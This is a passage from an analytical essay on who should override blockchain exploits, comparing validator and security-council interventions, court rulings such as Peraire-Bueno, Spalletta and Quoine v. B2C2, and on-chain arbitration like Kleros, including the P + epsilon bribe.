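The thieves also used THORChain, a network that swaps coins between blockchains without a company in charge. They had moved about 80% of the stolen SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and turned it into bitcoin there, according to a headline from the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒, in *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026). THORChain's operators have a history of resisting calls to halt such trades. After the Bybit theft in February 2025, a few of them voted to stop trading in ether, others quickly reversed the vote, and a leading developer quit. Yet a month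 earlier, the operators had paused THORChain's own lending service because it could not pay its debts. It is hard to call their resistance principled when they intervened to protect their own system's solvency but were much less willing to do so for somebody else's customers.

| Case | Did the code permit the move? | Who intervened | Amount affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperliquid, March 2025 | Yes, with the help of outside markets | Validators | Paper loss of about $12 million |
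| Cetus on Sui, May 2025 | Yes | Validators with 90.9% of the stake | About $162 million |
| Kelp on Arbitrum, April 2026 | No, forged message | Nine of twelve council members | About $71 million |
| Binance, October 2026 | No, apparently a compromised laptop | Token issuers and Arbitrum's council | Almost $3 billion |

Nearly all of the money in the table was taken using stolen access. Operators have a good record of stopping thieves, but that record is weak evidence of how well they would judge a disputed exploit. The two cases that involved permitted moves went very differently.

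### Capture and self-interest

Critics worry that powerful groups will capture the override by gaining enough influence over the people who hold it to use it for themselves. Token votes are an obvious target. The DAO's vote on giving Binance back its ether and ARB needed a quorum of 150 million ARB, which would have cost about $23 million at early November prices, less than the assets at stake were worth. Buying that many tokens would push up their price, and other holders could vote against the buyer. But the cost of a quorum is still uncomfortably low relative to the assets at stake, and the thieves had taken 74.56 million ARB, about half a quorum.

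Turnout is too low to offer much protection. Holders voted about 200 million ARB in the May poll on the Kelp ether, around 2% of the total supply and a smaller share than the ether that was voted on the DAO fork. The nearly unanimous result probably reflected a real consensus, because it is hard to find anyone who wanted the thief to keep the money. But with so few people voting, whichever side had more at stake could decide a more contested question.

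Self-interest was easy to find in the Kelp case. Whale Alert's *Arbitrum DAO Votes to Unlock $70 Million for Kelp DAO Exploit Relief* (2026) reports that the original plan would have sent the ether to a wallet run by Aave Labs, Kelp and two other firms, any three of which could spend it, and that Aave had drafted a clause protecting participants from legal claims. Aave had lent against the stolen tokens and Kelp had relied on a single verifier, so both had good reasons beyond sympathy for users to want the relief fund to succeed. Almost anyone who knows enough about a system to repair it will also have an interest in the outcome, and a rule that excluded all such people would leave almost nobody competent to act. It seems more realistic to keep interested parties from deciding where the money goes.

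A harder objection is that nobody has defined what the power is for. Several forum participants who welcomed the April freeze raised this immediately. Robby Greenfield, replying to the *Security Council Emergency Action* report, supported the recovery but noted that nothing prevented the council from adding the function again for other purposes. The council could use it to impersonate anyone, not only a thief. Another participant asked whether the authorities had to request such an action, how soon a vote had to follow and what would prevent abuse. The council had acted under its general emergency authority and had published no criteria for taking someone's ether.

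### Limits on emergency powers

The usual safeguard is a supermajority. Requiring more signatures makes abuse harder, but it also makes it easier for a few absent members to block a rescue. Suppose that each of twelve members has an 80% chance of being reachable during the first hour, independently of the others:

| Signatures required | Absences that block action | Chance that enough members are reachable |
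|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 98% |
| 9 | 4 | 79% |
| 11 | 2 | 27% |

The 80% figure is invented, and a council can keep calling people for longer than an hour. But speed is operators' main advantage over courts, and a threshold of eleven would lose most of it. Nine of twelve looks like a reasonable compromise. It offers less protection if the members are friends, work in the same industry and hear the same account from the same people, because their signatures are not really independent.

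Publishing the conditions for an override in advance would address the problem of scope more directly. A council could commit to moving assets only when somebody has obtained them through stolen keys or forged messages. That rule would have covered Kelp and probably Binance, but not Cetus or JELLY. A wider rule that included exploits would need a test for which permitted moves count as exploits. For example, a move might count if no informed participant could have thought the makers intended the result. Cetus would easily qualify, while JELLY would be arguable. The council would still have to use judgment, but users could rely on a published test and critics could hold the council to it.

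Published triggers have a drawback, because thieves can read them too. A rule that the council acts only on losses above $10 million would encourage thefts of $9 million. The council could keep its monitoring methods private while publishing the grounds on which it acts, much as police forces do.

Several people also want expiry dates, but their effect depends on what expires. If the power itself lapses, users gain certainty and lose protection, as the users of Balancer's older pools did. If each freeze lapses unless the members renew it, the council can't make a freeze permanent by doing nothing. But the period has to be long enough for the members to decide. Arbitrum's full procedure takes about 49 days, so a 30-day freeze would return the money to the thief before the procedure ended. New York's restraining notices last a year, which suggests that courts have met the same problem.

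The most useful limit is probably to separate freezing assets from deciding who receives them. A mistaken freeze does harm but can be lifted, whereas money sent to the wrong person may never come back. It therefore makes sense to let a small group freeze assets quickly but require a slower and broader decision before anyone receives them. After the Binance theft, the dollar-token issuers froze assets within the hour on their own judgment, but issuers and custodians wanted a formal legal basis before returning anything, according to Basis Desk's *Binance Wins Abu Dhabi Court Order to Recover Frozen Hack Assets* (2026). The court order, which told 18 firms to keep the assets frozen, came about three weeks after the theft.

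Arbitrum's council observes the same division as a rule, but the code does not enforce it. The nine signatures that sent Kelp's ether to a holding address could have sent it anywhere, and the procedure for releasing it uses the same trick with the Inbox. To enforce the division in code, designers would have to give the council a narrower tool, such as a function that can block an address but cannot spend from it, and put all upgrades behind a delay. The council could then no longer repair a bug in two hours. Designers have to decide whether they fear bugs or misuse of the council's power more, and they have good reason to fear bugs while a chain's code is still changing quickly.

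Binance's request to the DAO shows how much procedure is now involved in disposing of assets. Binance posted its proposal on 5 November 2026 and offered to compensate the Arbitrum Foundation, the council's members and the company that develops Arbitrum's software, without limit, for any legal claims. By 2 December, votes in favour had reached 160.6 million ARB, enough for a quorum, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). Voting was due to close two days later, and at least 18 more days had to pass before the assets could move.

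Courts were involved well before then. The US Department of Justice sought forfeiture of more than $1.1 billion of the stolen assets (*United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency*, 2026). On 1 December the Abu Dhabi court approved a six-week deadline for holders to hand over the assets they had frozen. Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026) listed the Arbitrum Foundation among those affected. Arbitrum's council had taken the assets in about four hours, but five weeks later its members were still voting on whether to return them while a judge set deadlines for the same assets.

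## The case for override by the courts

The Abu Dhabi court could give orders to the companies that held Binance's stolen assets, even though it could not edit a blockchain. Supporters of override by the courts think disputes about exploits should generally end this way. People who write or use a smart contract are still subject to the law where they live. They can agree on almost any price or procedure, but most legal systems will not enforce an agreement that one side may defraud the other, even if it is written as code. Jay Clayton, then the U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York, took this view of an exploit in his office's *Maryland Man Charged With Defrauding Crypto Exchange Of Over $50 Million* (2026), saying that stealing from a crypto exchange is stealing and that the claim that "crypto is different" does not change that.

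Many of the people who lose money also never really agreed to the code, such as savers who could not read it and people who bought MNGO on exchanges outside Mango Markets. Judges have long dealt with small print and can refuse to enforce a hidden or outrageous term, whereas a smart contract executes every term.

Courts also have better procedures than operators do. The accused can answer before an independent judge, who normally gives reasons that a higher court can review. The JELLY trader got no such hearing from Hyperliquid's validators, who had an interest in the result.

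These are reasons to let courts decide, but they are little help in predicting who will win. A judge can rule only on the charge or claim brought, and an exploit that is not fraud may still be computer misuse or a breach of contract. In the autumn of 2026, prosecutors in Manhattan won one federal case and lost another less than six weeks apart. Both cases concerned people who had made tens of millions of dollars from flaws in software.

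### Did the Peraire-Bueno brothers deceive anyone?

Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, two brothers who had studied at MIT, took about $25 million from trading bots in April 2023. The bots made money from "sandwiches". When such a bot detects that somebody is about to buy a token, it buys first, then sells right after the customer's purchase pushes up the price. The customer pays more than necessary and the bot keeps the difference.

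A sandwich works only if the transactions run in the right order. Most Ethereum validators use MEV-Boost, a program that lets specialist firms called builders choose and order the transactions in a block. A relay passes the block from the builder to the validator, but keeps its contents secret until the validator commits to the block by signing its header, a short summary. Without this secrecy, a validator could read the bots' trades and rearrange them.

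The brothers got around it as follows:

1. They ran validators themselves, and they sent out eight bait transactions that looked like ordinary purchases.
2. Bots prepared sandwiches, with their own purchases just before the bait and their sales just after it.
3. The brothers' validator signed a header in which two important fields contained only zeros.
4. The Ultrasound relay did not check those fields and released the contents of the block.
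5. The brothers published a different block. The bots' purchases still went through, but the brothers had replaced the bait with sales of their own, so the bots had paid for tokens they could no longer sell at a profit.

The whole exchange took about 12 seconds. *Why the Falsified Fields Didn't Matter* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes an example from the trial in which a bot gave up $2.3 million for tokens worth $8.25.

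Prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud and two related conspiracies, so they had to identify a material misrepresentation. DL News reports that they pointed to the switch from a purchase to a sale and to the invalid signature. Blockworks' *Crypto trials need clearer explanations of DeFi and its rules* quotes their broader theory that the brothers had committed fraud by "holding themselves out as an honest validator". A jury heard three weeks of technical evidence in 2025 and deliberated for three days without reaching a verdict, according to Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025).

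Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers on every count on 16 November 2026. She found that the falsified fields "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient", because the relay never read them. She accepted that the scheme "may have frustrated the spirit" of MEV-Boost's design, but did not think that was enough for fraud. Ethereum, she wrote, is "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". She also noted that the trades did not take place on a regulated market whose rules prohibited them (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*).

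Clarke wrote that she was not ruling on whether the conduct was "right or moval", or on whether it violated laws that prosecutors had not invoked. Her ruling therefore does not make such trades legal, although some headlines presented it as a victory for "code is law".

Clarke's reasoning about the zeros seems right, even if the result is uncomfortable. Fraud requires a falsehood capable of influencing somebody's decision. The zeros did matter to the scheme, because other computers on the network would reject a block with that header, which kept the relay's version from competing with the brothers' version. But this happened after the relay had released the contents.

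It also suggests that fraud law can do little about software exploits. A false statement can deceive a program only if the program acts on it but cannot verify it, as with an applicant's income. Most exploits involve no such statement, because the attacker just calls functions and the contract calculates the result.

The owners of a lending platform or a relay could try to close the gap by publishing terms of use, a point that also came up in the Eisenberg ruling. This would be much harder for Ethereum, since no company runs it and nobody has the authority to write terms for all its users. Prosecutors' "honest validator" theory would in effect have supplied those terms. Protos's *Judge acquits 'MEV brothers' over $25M Ethereum exploit* (2026) reports that Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy group, worried the theory would let the government impose its own code of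 conduct on validators. His worry was reasonable because Ethereum's software describes how validators should behave, but its designers did not write it as a criminal code.

The brothers' lawyers also argued, in Steptoe's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motions to Dismiss* (2024), that the brothers had no fair notice that prosecutors would treat such trades as crimes. The case went to trial anyway, but the argument is still a problem for anyone who wants courts to decide, because participants can at least read code before they act. The brothers had to wait three and a half years to learn whether they had committed fraud, and twelve jurors who had heard all the evidence could not agree on the answer.

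The ruling is probably final. Unlike Eisenberg, the brothers never had a jury verdict against them, and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Martin Linen Supply* (1977) that prosecutors cannot appeal when a judge acquits after the jury deadlocks. The right of appeal, one of the attractions of courts, therefore favors defendants in criminal cases, and no higher court will review Clarke's reasoning unless another case raises the same issue.

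### Did Spalletta damage a computer?

Jonathan Spalletta, a cybersecurity consultant from Maryland, exploited the exchange Uranium Finance twice in April 2021. On 8 April he repeatedly withdrew more rewards than Uranium owed him, taking about $1.4 million in total. He returned all but about $386,000, which Uranium let him keep as a "bug bounty", a payment normally made to someone who reports a flaw. Prosecutors later called the bounty a sham that he had extorted. Like Eisenberg's settlement with the members of Mango Markets, the agreement did not protect him from prosecution.

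The second exploit, on 28 April, used an arithmetic error. Each of Uranium's pools held two tokens, and a trader could put in one and take out the other. Leaving fees aside, a correct pool allows a trade only if the product of its two balances afterwards is at least as large as it was before. Uranium's programmers had written the two sides of this comparison on different scales, so the pools allowed trades that cut the product to as little as a hundredth of its previous value.

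Suppose that a pool holds 1,000 units of each token, and a trader puts in 10 units of the first:

| | Correct pool | Uranium's pool |
|---|---|---|
| Product before the trade | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Smallest product allowed afterwards | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| First token after the deposit | 1,010 | 1,010 |
| Most the trader can take of the second token | About 9.9 | About 990 |

Spalletta used the error to take about $53.3 million from 26 pools, and Uranium shut down. He stole no password and used functions open to every trader, so both episodes were exploits in the strict sense.

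Prosecutors charged him with computer fraud and money laundering rather than wire fraud, which meant they did not have to show that he had made a false statement to a smart contract. His lawyers argued in July 2026 that he had done nothing malicious with Uranium's code, according to Law360's *No Hack Involved In Alleged $53M Crypto Heist, Judge Hears*. In their closing speech, they told the jury that he had not damaged the exchange, according to Law360's *Uranium Heist Didn't 'Damage' Crypto Exchange, Jury Hears*. The jury convicted him on 7 October after about two hours, Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist* reports.

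The law behind the charge, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, contains several offences. A federal court in Seattle quoted the two most relevant here in *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Counts 2 Through 8* (2022): intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, and intentionally causing damage to a computer without authorization. The ten-year maximum sentence for Spalletta's computer fraud count and his lawyers' emphasis on damage suggest that prosecutors used the damage offence.

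This was probably a sensible choice, given the Supreme Court's decision on access in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a number plate in a police database. He had a valid password, but department policy forbade such searches. The court held by six votes to three that he had not committed computer fraud. It adopted a "gates-up-or-down" test, under which a person either can or cannot enter a particular part of a computer system. If the gate is up, entering with a bad motive isn't a crime under this statute.

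A public smart contract accepts instructions from anyone, so its gate appears to be fully open. Spalletta could have argued that he was no more an intruder than Van Buren. The Supreme Court left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether written policies count too. That question matters less for a system like Uranium if, like many such exchanges, it had few written rules.

It is also unclear who owns the computer that an exploiter accesses, since thousands of machines run the same contract. Courts are still working out what access means in much simpler settings. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) discusses a ruling in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI company, over software that visits websites for its users. The law firm concludes that liability is less likely if the user's own device contacts the other system than if an AI agent does so directly, and notes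 that the court did not rule on more autonomous agents.

The damage offence avoids some of these problems, because someone allowed to use a computer may still not be allowed to damage it. But it is debatable whether Spalletta caused any damage. The statute defines damage as an impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information, and *Van Buren* described it as technological harm, such as corrupted files. Uranium's contracts contained the same code after the exploit as before, and they recorded the new balances correctly. Prosecutors could answer that traders can't use an exchange whose pools are empty, so the system was no longer available to them. The defence could reply that draining an exchange's funds doesn't impair its computer system.

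The defence's argument is stronger than the jury's two-hour deliberation suggests. Jurors do not give reasons, and these jurors had seen chat messages in which Spalletta wrote that he "did a crypto heist", as Law360's *Uranium Finance Jury Sees 'I Did A Crypto Heist' Chat* reports. In another message, he said he had exploited a bug in a smart contract. These admissions are good evidence of his intent, but they do not establish whether draining a pool counts as damaging a computer. No jury considered that question in the case of Shakeeb Ahmed, an engineer who had exploited two other smart contract systems, because he pleaded guilty to computer fraud in 2023.

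Spalletta, now convicted, faces up to 10 years in prison for computer fraud and 20 for money laundering, according to *Maryland Man Convicted of $50M Crypto Heist* (McClallen, 2026). If he appeals, the Second Circuit may have to decide whether emptying a contract through its own functions is damage. That ruling would matter more to future exploiters than the verdict, because it would bind trial courts in New York.

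The two Manhattan cases are consistent because different offences require different proof. Prosecutors might even have had a stronger access case against the Peraire-Buenos than against Spalletta. The relay was an identifiable computer, and its operators meant to hide a block's contents until a validator had committed to it. A court could describe that as a gate that was down, although the brothers would answer that the relay itself had opened it. Clarke's remark about uncharged crimes doesn't settle this argument.

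### Did a mistake undo the trades?

A victim who sues in contract does not have to prove a crime. The best-known case about mistakes in trades between programs is *Quoine v. B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in February 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 was a trading firm whose software placed orders on it.

On 19 April 2017, Quoine's price-quoting program failed because staff had changed some passwords without updating it, which left very few orders on the market. Quoine's software then wrongly flagged a collateral shortfall for some customers who had borrowed to trade, and began buying ether for them at the best price on offer.

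The best price came from B2C2's program. Maxime Boonen, who had written most of it, had included a fallback price of about 10 bitcoin per ether for times when the program had too few orders to calculate a proper one. Ether was trading at about 0.04 bitcoin, so the fallback was about 250 times the market price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, worth roughly $3.7 million at the time. At the market price, it would have received about 12 bitcoin.

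Quoine's chief technology officer noticed the next day and reversed the trades. B2C2 sued, relying on Quoine's written terms, which made an order irreversible once the exchange filled it. Quoine answered that the trades were void because its customers had made a mistake. Under Singapore law, one side's mistake about a fundamental term can make a contract void if the other side actually knew of it. A court can also set the contract aside if the other side ought to have known of the mistake and acted unconscionably.

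B2C2's program had no beliefs about anyone's mistakes, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted. Four of the five looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew. The software was deterministic, meaning it always did the same thing in the same circumstances, so they reasoned that its behaviour reflected what he had in mind when he wrote it. They also considered what he knew up to the time of the trades. Quoine could have succeeded if Boonen had set the price knowing that only a mistaken customer would accept it, and had meant to profit from such mistakes, but they found that he had not.

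The majority also reasoned that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contract. The customers knew, themselves or through their software, that they were offering bitcoin for ether at the best available price. They wrongly assumed that the exchange would never fill an order so far from the market price.

Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. Nobody was watching when the programs traded, so he thought it artificial to ask what the person who had earlier written one of them knew. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. In his view, such a trader would have realized at once that something had gone badly wrong, so he would have let the reversal stand.

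His approach gives the more sensible result here, since B2C2 had done nothing to earn a 250-fold profit, but its limits are unclear. A price 250 times the market rate is plainly an error, but a price twice the market rate may just reflect a sudden shortage, and traders would have to wait for a judge to tell them which trades were final. The majority's approach is more predictable, although it offers little help to people who lose money because a program's author was merely careless.

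Exploiters are usually in a weaker position than Boonen. The owner in the shared-pot example noticed the missing check before sending the program to register ten times, and the DAO attacker must have known about the flaw in the split function, so a claimant could probably prove knowledge in both cases. But the majority's other reason would still be an obstacle, because the victims of an exploit are typically mistaken about what the software will do. They would have to persuade a court that this was a mistake about the terms, and their success would depend on how the court reads the code and any accompanying text.

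The majority's method is also hard to apply to software that learns. Simon Thorley, who decided the case at trial, observed that the law would have to develop for computers that could be said to have a mind of their own. A programmer may not know what such a program will offer or why, so a court that looks for the programmer's knowledge at the time of programming might find none.

In *Quoine*, the court held that an override was a breach of contract, so supporters of override by the courts can't simply count the case as a success. Quoine had undone trades made at an absurd price, much as Hyperliquid's validators did, and it owed B2C2 damages because its own terms had promised finality. Although Quoine had written terms and a central database rather than a blockchain, the case suggests that operators who want the power to reverse trades should say so beforehand.

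### Code that nobody controls

Spalletta laundered much of Uranium's money through Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that mix many people's deposits so that outsiders cannot easily match withdrawals to depositors. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, mainly because North Korean hackers used it. The sanctions made it illegal for Americans to deal with the contracts.

Six users sued, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* in November 2024. The sanctions law allows the government to block property in which a foreign person has an interest. The judges held that the core contracts were not property, because nobody could own them. In 2020 the developers had given up their power to change the code, and no one could switch it off or keep anyone else from using it. North Korean hackers could keep using it even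 while sanctions were in force. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

The ruling interprets one statute and does not protect everyone connected with such a contract from legal action. Prosecutors had already charged two of Tornado Cash's founders in 2023 over how they ran the service. But the facts behind the ruling would cause the same difficulty in any court, because a judge can order a person to stop a program only if someone is able to stop it.

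Designers can therefore put a contract largely beyond the control of courts if they are willing to give up their own control too. But then nobody can rescue the users when something goes wrong, as Balancer found with its older pools. People who fear governments more than bugs may find this trade-off worthwhile.

### Must developers change their code?

Most blockchains have people who could write a change to the code, and a claimant might ask a court to make them do it. Tulip Trading, a Seychelles company associated with the computer scientist Craig Wright, tried this in England. It said hackers had deleted its private keys, leaving it unable to move about 111,000 bitcoin, then worth more than $4 billion. It sued developers of several Bitcoin networks, arguing that they owed owners a duty to write software that would restore its control of the coins.

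A High Court judge rejected the claim in 2022 without a trial. She thought owners could hardly be said to entrust their property to a shifting group of software developers. The Court of Appeal allowed the claim to go ahead in February 2023. Colin Birss, who gave the leading judgment, thought it arguable that developers who control a network's software make decisions on behalf of all its owners, much as trustees do. If so, they might have to act for an owner who can't access their coins, as well as avoid harming anyone.

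The developers argued that they had no such control, because operators could refuse any change they wrote. The Court of Appeal treated this as a factual dispute for a trial, but no trial took place. In March 2024 another judge rejected Wright's claim to have invented Bitcoin, and in a written judgment that May found that Wright had forged documents on a large scale to support it. Tulip dropped its case the same year.

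If developers owed such a duty, the owners of the frozen Parity wallets could sue Ethereum's developers, and volunteers who fix bugs in their spare time could face claims for billions of dollars. Many of them might stop volunteering or hide their names. Even a claimant who won would get only a piece of software, which operators would still have to install. The developers' argument about control therefore has some force, although it is weaker on networks whose operators install every update without reading it.

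### Missing defendants and slow cases

Courts depend on finding somebody to sue or arrest. Spalletta lived in Maryland, and Eisenberg had identified himself on Twitter. Andean Medjedovic, a Canadian mathematics student, became the suspect in a 2021 exploit of a fund called Indexed Finance, and an Ontario judge issued a warrant for his arrest after he failed to appear. He was still at large when US prosecutors charged him in February 2025 over that exploit and a larger one in 2023, involving about $65 million in all. Members of the Lazarus Group are also unlikely to appear in court.

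Courts can act against unknown defendants if the money reaches a company that will obey a court order. In December 2019 the High Court in London froze bitcoin paid as a ransom to unknown blackmailers, and it ordered the exchange holding the coins to help identify the blackmailers. Orders like this can take days rather than years. They are of little use while the assets are at an address that only the thief controls.

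Final decisions take much longer. It took almost three years to settle whether Quoine could reverse 13 trades. Prosecutors unsealed the charges against Spalletta almost five years after his first exploit, and the verdict came six months later. Agents had seized about $31 million of the Uranium money in February 2025, nearly four years after the exchange closed. That recovery was substantial, but it came too late for users who needed their savings in 2021.

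Cost limits who can use the courts. A trading firm with $3.7 million at stake can pay for an appeal, while a user who has lost $2,000 can't sensibly hire a lawyer and a blockchain analyst to pursue a stranger abroad. Such users need a prosecutor to take up the case or somebody to organize a group claim. Prosecutors prefer large losses and defendants they can find, so the courts leave many victims with small losses with the outcome the code produced.

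### The legal tests side by side

| Question for the court | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did a false statement influence its recipient? | Peraire-Bueno, 2026 | No, and the judge acquitted both brothers |
| Did the trader manipulate a market price? | Eisenberg, 2024–2025 | The jury convicted him, but the judge vacated the verdict because of venue |
| Did the user enter a part of the computer that was off limits? | *Van Buren*, 2021 | No, because a bad motive does not make permitted access a crime |
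| Did the user damage a computer without authorization? | Spalletta, 2026 | The jury convicted him |
| Did the programmer know that the other side was mistaken about the terms? | *Quoine v. B2C2*, 2020 | No, and the exchange broke its contract by reversing the trades |
| Can the government sanction code that nobody controls as property? | *Van Loon*, 2024 | No |
| Must developers change code for an owner who has lost access? | *Tulip Trading*, 2023 | Arguable, but the case ended before trial |

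## The case for arbitration courts built into the code

Many disputes are too small to justify a lawsuit or a hard fork, and supporters of built-in arbitration often focus on these. They want participants to name a tribunal in the smart contract before any money goes in and to let it decide who gets the money if they disagree, which makes the override one of the published rules.

In the shared-pot example, the contract could hold every payment for a week and let any owner object. Three jurors would decide whether the program that registered ten times was entitled to 100 units, and the contract would pay according to their ruling. The program's owner couldn't complain that the rules had changed after the fact, and no validator would have to alter the ledger. Unlike the members of a security council, the jurors would not be insiders.

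An arbitration clause in a lending contract at least gives savers who can't read the contract somebody to complain to, even though they can't read the clause either.

### A dispute in Kleros

Kleros, a tribunal that has run on Ethereum since 2019, decides cases only for contracts that have named it as arbitrator. *Kleros Long Paper* (Lesaege, George and Ast, 2021) explains the tribunal with a small dispute in which Alice, in France, hires Bob, in Guatemala, to build a website and thinks his work is poor.

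1. **Escrow.** Alice's payment sits in a smart contract that names Kleros, the number of jurors and the possible rulings: reimburse Alice, give Bob another week, or pay Bob.
2. **Staking.** People who want to serve as jurors lock up Kleros's token, PNK, in a specialised court that suits their skills.
3. **Selection.** The software draws jurors at random, and each person's chance is proportional to the tokens they have staked. It can draw a large holder several times for one case, which gives that holder several votes.
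4. **Voting.** Jurors read the evidence and the court's written policy. Each submits a scrambled version of their vote and reveals the vote itself only after voting closes, which makes it harder to copy others.
5. **Payment.** The ruling with the most votes wins, and the escrow contract carries it out. Jurors who voted for it share the fees and the deposits that the other jurors lose.
6. **Appeal.** Either party can pay for a new jury with twice as many members plus one, so 3 jurors become 7, then 15, then 31. After enough appeals, the case moves to a more general court with a larger pool of jurors.

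Suppose each of three jurors can earn a $10 fee and lose a $20 deposit. Jurors 1 and 2 vote for Alice, and Juror 3 votes for Bob.

| | Juror 1 | Juror 2 | Juror 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody appeals, so Alice wins | +$25 | +$25 | −$20 |
| Bob appeals and wins | −$20 | −$20 | +$70 |

In the first row, Jurors 1 and 2 split $30 in fees and Juror 3's $20 deposit. In the second, Kleros pays the original jurors according to the final result, so Juror 3 alone collects the $30 in fees and the other two jurors' deposits. Lesaege and colleagues call this the "lone voice of reason" effect. A juror who expects an appeal therefore has to predict both what the other two jurors think and what a larger jury would decide.

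### Why matching others might produce the truth

Jurors in a built-in arbitration court are anonymous and don't care who wins. *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (2022) points out that if they earned a fixed fee, they could vote at random without reading anything. The software pays them for agreeing with each other because it has no way to check whether their votes are right.

Supporters hope the truth will be a Schelling point, the answer people choose when they want to match each other but can't communicate. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if they had made no plans. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Similarly, a juror who expects the others to follow the evidence can best match them by following it too.

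Lesaege and colleagues work out when careful jurors earn more than lazy ones. Let *f* be the fee, *D* the deposit, *M* the number of jurors, *e* the cost of the effort, *p* the chance that a careful juror picks the winning answer, and *t* the chance that a lazy juror does. If all the other jurors are careful, the expected earnings are:

- careful juror: (*f* + *D*)(1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*) − *D* − *e*
- lazy juror: (*t*/*p*)(*f* + *D*)(1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*) − *D*

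Suppose three jurors are each offered a $10 fee, reviewing a case carefully takes $5 worth of effort, and a careful juror has a 90% chance of picking the winner. Without a deposit, a juror who flips a coin earns $5.55 on average, while a careful one earns only $4.99. With a $20 deposit, the careful juror still earns about $5 on average, but the coin-flipper loses $3.35.

The deposit has to be larger if one side usually wins. In a court where freelancers win 70% of cases, a juror who always votes for the freelancer would still make about $3.30 per case with a $20 deposit. A deposit of about $35 would make that habit unprofitable.

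These calculations assume that the other jurors are careful. If they all vote for the freelancer without reading, a juror profits most by doing the same. A juror who notices a forged invoice that the others will probably miss also has a reason to ignore it. Critics call this the "lowest common denominator" problem. Kleros's reply, in Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Kleros*, is partly that deposits make lazy voting a losing strategy on average. That is a decent answer to laziness, but it doesn't help the juror who noticed more than the others. The prospect of an appeal helps somewhat, since a larger jury is more likely to include others who notice the forgery.

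In 2020 nobody had measured how often Kleros decided cases wrongly, so *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) described the claim that Kleros jurors converge on the truth as conjecture. High agreement among jurors wouldn't settle the question, because they earn money by agreeing with each other.

### The P + epsilon bribe

*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015), published more than a year before the DAO exploit, describes a cheap way to corrupt such a vote. Buterin credits the idea to the computer scientist Andrew Miller. Jurors receive a reward P for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. The briber promises slightly more than P (epsilon denotes a tiny amount) to everyone who votes for the briber's side, but only if that side loses the vote.

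Suppose P is $10, the evidence favours Alice, and Bob promises $11. He puts the money in a smart contract so that jurors can be sure he will pay.

| | You vote for Alice | You vote for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote for Alice | $10 | $11, all from Bob |
| Most others vote for Bob | $0 | $10 |

A juror who votes for Bob earns more in both rows. If every juror cares only about money, they all vote for Bob, he wins, and he owes nothing. The bribe works even if every juror is convinced it will fail, because Bob has taken over the risk of being in the minority.

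Deposits make the bribe harder to finance. If a juror in the minority also loses $20, Bob has to promise more than $30 instead of more than $10. But this only increases the amount he has to set aside, and he gets it all back if the bribe works. Larger deposits also deter honest people from serving as jurors, because they will sometimes be in the minority on a difficult case.

Appeals force Bob to bribe larger and larger juries. At $31 per juror, he would have to set aside $93 for the first jury, $217 for the second and $961 for the fourth. The lone-voice effect raises the bribes further, because a first-round juror who holds out while the other two accept the bribe gets $70 if Alice wins on appeal. Bob would have to offer that juror more than $90. But Alice has to pay the appeal fees. At $10 per juror, these are $70 for the first appeal and $310 for the third, in a dispute over a couple of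 hundred dollars. Kleros's designers let outsiders fund an appeal in return for a share of the losing side's stake, but they concede that outsiders will usually fund both sides only if they disagree strongly about who will win.

Buterin also considered having jurors agree to split their votes so that Alice narrowly wins and almost half of them collect Bob's bribe. But each juror would earn more by voting for Bob with certainty, so they would break the agreement.

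The last defence is to fork the token. If an attacker buys most of the PNK and forces through a false ruling, the other holders can start a copy of the court in which the attacker's tokens have no influence. The attacker is then left with tokens for a court that nobody trusts. Lesaege and colleagues proposed a formal procedure for this, but in 2021 the community would still have had to copy the court by hand. Under their proposal, the disputed contract still pays out according to the majority's ruling, so Alice would lose her money even if the attacker lost more. An honest disagreement over a difficult case could also split the community.

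These attacks may be rarer in practice than in theory. Buterin noted that the same bribe should work against Bitcoin's miners, yet Bitcoin had survived, perhaps because enough people behave honestly without being paid to. But the court's code permits every step of the bribe, which makes the bribe an exploit of the institution meant to deal with exploits.

### Augur and UMA

Two other systems use token holders to establish facts. Augur, a prediction market where people bet on future events, launched on Ethereum in 2018. Anyone who thinks a reported result is wrong can stake Augur's token on a different answer, and each new challenge requires a larger stake. Past a certain threshold, Augur splits into parallel versions, one for each answer, and holders must choose which version to move their tokens to. The designers expected traders to use only the truthful version, which would make tokens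 in the others nearly worthless. The final appeal is therefore to the market, and Kleros's proposed fork follows this model.

A 2018 Augur market on which party would control the US House of Representatives after the midterm elections shows the difficulty. The market's end date fell before the new members took their seats, so a literal reading favoured the Republicans, although nearly everyone had bet on who would win the election. The dispute ended before Augur split in two, but if it had split, neither version would have been plainly false.

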